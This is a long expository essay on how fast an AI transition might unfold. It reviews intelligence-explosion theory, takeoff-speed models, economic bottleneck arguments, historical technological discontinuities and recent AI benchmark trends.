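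## Theoretical arguments about the speed of the transition

A forecaster who is good at extending trends may still miss when a trend will speed up. To predict that, people rely on theories about what causes AI progress and economic growth. According to the oldest theory, AI will improve itself faster and faster. Researchers have since studied the conditions under which this would happen and what could stop it.

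### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

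Good's conclusion also needs an assumption about how large each improvement is. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better still, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on the one before, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise argue that Good's intelligence explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if research depends on something AI can't supply.

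In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how sudden the transition would be on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected that, past a critical point, an AI improving itself would become superintelligent within weeks or less, so a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate improvements at many organizations, which would trade with and learn from each other. He also thought that intelligent machines could make the economy grow much faster, so the two disagreed more about whether one project would capture the growth than about whether growth would speed up.

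The gap of about two months between the leading American AI companies seems to fit Hanson's view better. But a small lead matters more if progress accelerates. At ten times today's pace, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at the current rate. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the growth from using intelligence to create more intelligence as an open problem.

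### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first. That version would already be extremely valuable. Christiano expects AI that can make the world economy grow by perhaps 50 percent a year to arrive years before AI that can make it double in a year.

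This reasoning underlies the test mentioned earlier, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Christiano expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling for the same reason. According to AI Impacts, output seems to have broken this pattern only before 3000 BC.

A takeoff that passes the test would still be very disruptive. If output doubled in four years and then again in the next year, the economy would quadruple in five years. A power station that took those five years to plan and build would open in an economy four times as large as when planning began. A country that fell four years behind an equal rival could have half the rival's output, and possibly a much weaker military.

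People who expect a slow takeoff think that weaker AI will have transformed the world before the most powerful systems exist, while people who expect a fast one think the world will still be fairly ordinary when somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage. In a later discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that he mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. In that scenario, there would be no period of extraordinary growth in which to react.

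The test can also mislead, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. In a simple model, a tiny part of the economy is driven by AI and grows by the same factor every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year. If the AI part triples every year, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, output rises by only about 67 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as fast. The AI part grows steadily in both cases, but it is too small to affect total output much until near the end.

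### The feedback model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff included investment in chips, better hardware, better software and the gradual automation of work. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten, reports that he expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years. It compares this transition to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25 percent chance that the transition would take less than a year for mental work, and an 80 percent chance that it would take less than ten.

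Davidson has since worked with the research organization Forethought on a narrower question: could better software alone cause an explosion if nobody added any chips? The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work.
- **L** is the amount of research labor.
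- **λ** measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers working at the same time. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1.
- **β** measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- **δ** is a constant.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises, because the easiest ideas have gone. Once AI does all the research, however, better software also means more researchers. If C is the fixed amount of computing power, then L = CA, and the growth rate becomes:

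δC^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if the ratio λ/β is above 1. If the ratio is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows down.

The table shows both cases with λ at 0.75 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio λ/β | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | 84% | 119% |
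| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 57 months |
| All ten doublings | 62 months | 295 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good. They take about five years in one case and almost 25 in the other, even though AI does all the research in both cases and progress starts at the same pace. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough to cause an explosion.

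If the doublings in the faster case could continue without limit, A would become infinite after about 75 months. titotal criticized a curve with the same property in the simulation behind *AI 2027*. In the feedback model, the shrinking doubling time follows from assumptions about research instead of being assumed directly, but those assumptions cannot hold forever either.

### Estimates of the ratio

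Researchers can estimate λ/β from past growth rates. For the growth rate δL^λ A^(−β) to stay constant, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI efficiency has been doubling about 1.33 times a year and research staff about 1.24 times a year. That gives a ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

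The table compares this with other estimates that Tadepalli collected. The chess estimate is by Ege Erdil and co-authors, and one of the computer vision estimates is from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The ranges do not all represent the same level of confidence.

| What the estimate measures | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
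| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 4. Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1.

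*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast progress could become. It averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates, giving λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. With these values, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

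A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.75 and the ratio between λ and β stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 30 months instead of 17. The ratio determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β, which is even harder to measure.

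Estimates of the ratio from historical data could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and some software improvements work well only on large models, so the ratio might be lower with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true ratio could be higher. Chan and colleagues also note that Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the people who wrote published papers, which is a rough substitute for the number of people doing relevant work.

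Even if the ratio is above 1, the result describes fully automated research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close today's partly automated research is to accelerating without more chips or people. Such acceleration would require AI research to become at least 15 percent more productive for each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that the current figure is about 9 percent and think it is rising.

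### Experiments, training runs and physical tests

The simple model assumes that research needs only labor. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. An AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, so the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. With so many researchers, progress would be limited by the computing power available to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used 10 percent.

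*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to study whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. In the paper's main model, extra researchers can, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. But if researchers have to test ideas on AI models as large as the best existing ones, the shortage could still hold them back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive.

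Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so research could keep accelerating. Their argument works if researchers can learn what they need from small models. But suppose a company has enough chips to run ten experiments a year at the scale of its best model. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can train a better model on the same chips, but an experiment at the new model's scale uses as many chips as before, so the company can still run only ten a year. The pace of research therefore depends more on whether ideas that work in small models also work in large ones than on how much compute it takes to repeat an old experiment.

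Training also takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the "generation time", which is how long AI takes to get from one improvement to the next. If this always takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of improvements fit into a year, and capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

Such a limit may matter only late in the process. The largest training runs can take three months or more. If every doubling required a new three-month run, the faster example above would proceed as before until the tenth doubling, by which time software would already be more than 500 times as good. From then on, doublings would come every three months instead of accelerating. Ord adds that a constant speedup could be dangerous too. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would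 still bring a decade of progress.

Outside computing, many tests involve chemicals, patients or machines. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates researchers who choose which hypothesis to test next. A very intelligent one picks the best available hypothesis 90 percent of the time and otherwise chooses at random, while an ordinary one picks the best only 10 percent of the time. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, their chances of success per test are:

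- very intelligent: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91
- ordinary: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The very intelligent researcher is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. This advantage never exceeds nine times (0.9/0.1), no matter how rare productive hypotheses are. Slow tests also set a minimum time. Even a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the simulated physical field, compared with 9.4 in a digital field where each test was 100 times as fast.

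These limits follow partly from how the simulation represents intelligence. A better scientist might also design faster tests, run many of them at once or replace some with computer models. The nine-fold limit also depends on how often people now pick the best hypothesis. If they do so 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the limit is 90-fold. The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that intelligence gives less of an advantage where researchers can't avoid slow tests. Luuk accepts that digital fields, including much of AI research, are an exception.

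### Tasks that must all be done

Slow tests are one example of how the work AI doesn't speed up limits the rise in output. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of those hours instant while the other 20 take as long as before. A worker can now finish five projects in the time one used to take, and improving AI's part of the work further can't raise output beyond that. If AI made its part only ten times faster, the project would take 28 hours and output would rise 3.6-fold. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, output rises at most by a factor of 1/(1−*s*).

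| Share of work AI makes instant | Largest possible output |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit |

Charles Jones has applied this idea to AI with the economists Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. As Tadepalli explains, rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain accelerating growth if other essential tasks lag behind, so the three treat full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Economists call this constraint a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't improve take up a growing share of total costs and end up determining the overall pace.

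However, output could reach this fivefold limit quickly or slowly, depending on how fast AI takes over the 80 percent. If output rose fivefold over ten years, the economy would grow by 17 percent a year, while over 50 years it would grow by 3.3 percent a year.

The limit is also higher if people can make up for less of one task by doing more of another. For example, a researcher might run many more automated analyses and spend less time choosing between them. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when tasks must be done in fixed proportions. For values between 0 and 1, the limit is (1−*s*)^(−1/(1−σ)). If *s* is 80 percent, the limit is 5 when σ is 0 and about 62 when σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research. Nobody has measured σ well for this kind of work, and Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible.

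Another reply is that AI will keep taking over the remaining tasks. Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of its test tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If people did 20 percent of the work at first, they would do 8 percent after one doubling and about 3 percent after two. Even with fixed proportions, the limit would rise from 5 to 12.5 and then to about 31. But this assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and no longer ones. A short task that calls for unusual judgment might remain a bottleneck for years.

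In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI both to take over tasks quickly and to use chips more efficiently, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks as they are automated. Efficiency is the weaker condition in 80 percent of simulations, and both conditions hold in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs. The rate of efficiency progress contributes the most uncertainty, and estimates of it differ by about a factor of ten.

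Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, apply similar reasoning to the whole path from invention to large-scale use. They list ten conditions, including cheap computing, capable robots, enough chip factories and no major war, and multiply their probabilities to get 0.4 percent. They count AI as transformative only if it does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Even if the three conditions on algorithms, fast learning and running costs were met, they would still give only about a 10 percent chance by 2043. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result. If each were 90 percent, the product would be 35 percent. Their calculation is a useful reminder that cheap, capable AI would still need factories, electricity and permission, but the result depends heavily on each guess.

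### Why estimates of economic growth differ so much

Daron Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, assuming it affects only a small part of the economy. As a simplified example, if AI cut costs by 14 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, total costs would fall by 0.7 percent, or about 0.07 points a year over ten years. Karger and colleagues report that Acemoglu thinks most of the tasks AI can currently affect are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both.

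Aghion and Simon Bunel get a larger estimate, 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, without assuming anything like AGI. The figure depends on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. They expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. Acemoglu's estimate is reasonable for modest AI over about a decade, but it is weak evidence about AI that can do most work.

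*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers AI that can flexibly replace human labor. Today, investment can quickly add machines but not people. In a standard model where machines account for a third of output, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26 percent. If investment could also add AI workers, doubling both the machines and the workforce would double output. Part of that output could pay for more machines and AI workers, so growth could be much faster than today even without better technology. If the larger workforce also produced new ideas, the same doubling would more than double output, and growth would accelerate.

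Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth about even odds by 2100 if such AI is developed. Their odds are not higher because regulation, physical limits or difficulty in controlling AI might prevent such growth. Countries with many workers don't automatically grow fast, and weak institutions could hold back an AI workforce too.

Much of the disagreement can be expressed as different values of *s*, the share of work AI can do. In Acemoglu's model, AI affects a few percent of work, so even making those tasks free would raise output only slightly. In Charles Jones's bottleneck argument, AI does most work, but some essential tasks remain and limit output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can replace people at everything that matters, which removes this limit. Going from 99 to 100 percent therefore makes a large difference, because at 99 percent output can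 rise 100-fold before the remaining tasks limit it, while at 100 percent only other constraints, such as energy or raw materials, can do so.

### What these models cannot establish

Growth models depend on what is measured. In chess, researchers often rate programs on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a program gains 50 points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow by about 33 percent a year. Ord points out that progress in chess is therefore linear on one natural scale and exponential on another. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so evidence that it is growing "faster than exponentially" may depend on the scale chosen.

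Some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord notes that an infinite METR time horizon would mean only that an AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, however long. The AI might still be bad at learning from experience or creative work.

Past data also can't show how long an acceleration would last. Chan and colleagues say that λ/β must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve beyond computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. An acceleration could end after software improved tenfold or a millionfold. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and then stalls. If two parts of training each use half the computing power and AI reduces one part's use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles.

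Explosive progress in software also need not lead to explosive economic growth. AI might get better very quickly at tasks with answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at managing a hospital or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. People who watch economic statistics might get little warning of it, and it would not by itself make their jobs easy to automate.

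Better measurements could still rule out some possibilities. Ord suggests that leading AI companies report how long each loop of improvement takes, and Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders could then check whether companies are running short of computing power for experiments, or whether the time between generations of AI has stopped falling.

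## What the history of technology suggests

Models of AI progress depend on quantities that are hard to measure, so some researchers look at how earlier technologies developed. They study how often technical performance has jumped far above its trend and how long inventions have taken to spread and raise economic output.

### The search for past jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented, minus the years since the previous record. A record that brought 100 years' worth of progress five years after the previous one therefore counts as a 95-year jump.

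A jump counted as large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell outside any plausible continuation of it.

According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of possible discontinuities by asking questions on Facebook and Quora, offering a cash bounty, and searching for images of graphs with abrupt rises. The researchers then chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data.

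Researchers found 88 jumps in technological progress, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these jumps, 39 were large. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
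| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
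| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aircraft gradually became faster after 1903, but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Anyone who had followed both the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

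I. J. Good expected something similar for AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety paper, quotes his 1959 suggestion that a "mechanical brain" would not be very useful until it was close to a critical size, which would make the transition very short.

### Nuclear weapons and chess programs

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful, as Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. By one estimate, this jump equaled 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming that explosives had improved exponentially since gunpowder. Other reasonable assumptions still give more than 3,000 years, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

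The jump in explosive power came mainly from the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Yudkowsky and others have compared AI to a different feature of nuclear technology, the chain reaction, in which adding a little more material makes an inert pile highly reactive. Grace points out that the jump is not evidence for that comparison.

Nuclear weapons also show how much the result depends on the measure. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 to build per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, although that price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts therefore found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

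AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for every small improvement. The wider study gives this some support. Sixteen measures of product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while six measures of how well a product did its main job had only two jumps between them, neither large. But a smooth trend in cost offers little reassurance if another measure matters more, as energy per weight did when nuclear weapons allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city.

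Computer chess was one of the smooth cases. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best program on a Swedish list never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at once. Grace describes the trend as so smooth that a 2008 result four years ahead of it stands out. The only other AI trend in the study was image recognition, where the 2012 program AlexNet was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years old. Two trends are too few to show that AI progresses smoothly.

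How sudden a jump looks also depends on the trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Growth then stalled, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for about 40 years. Some models of AI progress also reach infinity at a finite date, but as this case shows, a real trend can follow such a curve for a long time and then stop.

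### From past jumps to a base rate for AI

Each trend averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years, and 32 percent of trends had at least one. Grace concluded that jumps are "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)".

AI Impacts treats the 32 percent as a loose upper bound because the researchers were looking for jumps. The blog post *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them (24 percent) had gone through a big jump, and guessed that a third of those jumps would prove large and robust, which gives 8 percent of the list.

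These were quick personal judgments, but they can be partly checked against research by AI Impacts, which had studied seven of the technologies that the post rated as plausible big jumps and found large, robust jumps in three. The true rate could be higher than either study implies, because a jump counts as robust only if good data survive from before it. AI Impacts did not count the fall in book prices after the invention of printing, for example.

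Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses AI Impacts' work to argue that general AI capabilities will probably not jump. It reasons that when thousands of researchers try to improve something, they divide the problem into many parts. If every part is necessary, a breakthrough in one still leaves the others limiting progress. If the parts can substitute for each other, a breakthrough in one adds little to the total. For example, doubling one of 100 equal contributions raises the total by 1 percent. The paper says the rarity of past jumps fits this reasoning, but that a large enough change in how people build AI could be an exception.

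The historical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper supports its low base rate of jumps by citing AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which calls the rate "extremely low" but describes the search for examples as unfinished, with about five confirmed. After the finished study, which the paper also cites, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had before.

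The historical record tests DeepMind's assumption only indirectly, because AI Impacts measured jumps against calendar time, while DeepMind expects progress to be smooth relative to computing power, data and research effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so part of the nuclear jump may reflect a jump in spending. In other fields, a discovery that took little work might be a jump relative to effort but not relative to calendar time.

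DeepMind has more direct evidence from AI itself. Researchers can predict a model's score on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points, using models trained with a tenth of the computing power. That rules out the most extreme surprises on such tests, but a 20-point error could still matter a lot.

### Electric motors in factories

A technology can improve in a jump and still take decades to affect the economy. The economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, compared computers with electricity to explain why rapid innovation had brought disappointing productivity growth. Power stations opened in New York and London in 1881, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, according to BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

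In steam-powered factories, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains that owners who switched to electricity at first replaced only the engine and kept the rest of the system. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines to suit the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that electricity saved energy, but that its more important benefit was getting more output from the same workers and equipment.

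Rebuilding a factory was expensive, and David argued that replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable. Electric motors did not supply half of factories' mechanical power until the 1920s. *AI as Normal Technology* relies partly on this history.

### Adoption across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) measured how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted them 47 years after their invention, and newer technologies spread faster.

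Their method relies on the fact that the use of a technology tends to grow along a similar curve in every country. If a country's curve has the usual shape but starts 30 years late, its adoption lag is 30 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) extends the method to measure how intensively countries use a technology after it arrives, with more intensive use producing a higher curve.

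Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied this approach to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, but it fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Some of this fall may be an artifact, because a technology invented in 2005 can't yet show a lag of 50 years. Once technologies arrive, developing economies use them about half as intensively as advanced ones, although the gap seems to be narrowing for those invented since 2000.

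These averages are a better guide to how long AI might take to change the whole world than to how fast it could change the countries that build it. Generative AI has reached much of the world in far less than 15 years.

### The automation alarm of the 1960s

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. American unemployment averaged 6.7 percent in 1961, and many people blamed automation. In 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution", which warned that computers and automatic machines would need fewer and fewer workers and proposed a guaranteed income.

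Congress set up a commission to study the problem. In 1966 the commission reported that unemployment had been high mainly because demand had grown too slowly, not because technological progress had sped up. By 1969 unemployment had fallen to 3.5 percent.

The episode is a good reason not to assume that machines cause every rise in unemployment. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do most jobs, because Simon overestimated what machines would be able to do, and the economy of the 1960s never had to adjust to machines that capable. Tax cuts and military spending also raised demand for workers, which may have hidden some of the job losses from automation.

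### Whether AI belongs in the same reference class

No earlier technology could do research or manage its own adoption. If AI can do both, past rates of change may be a poor guide. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely become strong enough to dominate, so forecasters need specific evidence that one driven by AI will. Estimates of whether better AI software would speed up AI research provide such evidence, but they are inconclusive.

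Another argument for a sudden arrival is that a company that builds one AGI can quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. This reply depends on a slightly worse AI already being in wide use. It would not hold if a company had kept several generations of AI to itself, or if earlier versions had fallen just short of doing a job alone.

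The electricity comparison also depends on how much firms gain by switching. A $1 million factory that saves $50,000 a year takes 20 years to pay for itself, so the owner may sensibly wait until the old one wears out. If it saves $250,000 a year, it pays for itself in four years. The history of electric motors is therefore a better guide to AI that makes firms somewhat more productive than to AI that cuts most of their costs. AI might also need less new equipment than electrification did, at least in office work.

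*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses historical base rates to estimate about a 10 percent chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump, then raises the estimate to 30 percent for AI. The post describes this adjustment as unprincipled and notes that the historical rates may apply only while people do the research.

### Jumps, fast growth and abrupt effects

If a technology makes one large, robust jump per thousand years, the chance of such a jump in any decade is about 1 percent for a single measure of AI capability. But the chance may depend more on the amount of progress than on the time that passes. If AI research made a century of progress in a decade, the chance would be closer to 10 percent. There are also many abilities that matter, from hacking to persuasion. If 20 independent abilities each had a 1 percent chance of jumping, there would be an 18 percent chance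 that at least one did. A jump in all of them at once would be much less likely.

Sharp increases in the speed of progress are easier to find. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed fairly abruptly, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discovery of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. A jump in AI capability could therefore be a warning of faster progress to come, though Grace says this pattern needs checking. It also has exceptions, such as the tallest Egyptian pyramid, after which nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

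Electricity shows that a technology's effects on society can start slowly and then become rapid. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, or more than 60 percent over the decade, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, call this acceleration a "discontinuity". It came almost 40 years after the first power stations, and the change was still much slower than the upheaval described in *AI 2027*.

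How abrupt a change seems also depends on who experiences it. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* objects that researchers can make almost anything look continuous if they study enough old records, and asks whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. European shipbuilders had improved their ships over centuries, but the Aztecs encountered the results all at once. People outside AI companies could experience AI progress just as suddenly if it is hidden from them, as Sarma and colleagues worry it might be.

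## What has been observed since capable AI came into wide use

Researchers now have several years of data on AI itself, so they no longer depend on comparisons with steamships and telegraphs. AI's general ability has grown faster since 2024, and perhaps faster again since late 2025, but its main measure has not jumped by anything close to a decade of progress. National economic statistics have changed little, but in a few fields, work that took experts years now takes days.

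### Faster progress or a jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Other models improved by 6 points a year. The table compares some of the record scores with a straight line fitted to all 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026.

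| Release | Model | Score | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 168 |

The last score, from Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, is six points above the line, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. The smallest jumps that AI Impacts counted in its history of technology equaled ten years of progress. Some of the six points may be measurement error, since Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

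A faster trend is more plausible than a jump. The record rose by 11.5 points between June and November, or about 27 points a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched the new record within about ten days. If Anthropic had made a unique breakthrough, its closest rival would probably have needed longer. Still, five months is a short period from which to infer a trend.

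Progress had also accelerated earlier. Epoch AI found that the index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40 percent faster that October. But Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

Progress can look more dramatic on a single benchmark. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while Claude Fable 5, released about half a year later, scored roughly 88 percent. Much of this gain was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75 percent.

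METR's time horizons are harder to interpret because doubling a task's length does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons may have grown quickly below 30 minutes without much improvement in the models. If they keep doubling at that pace beyond 30 minutes, the models must be improving faster.

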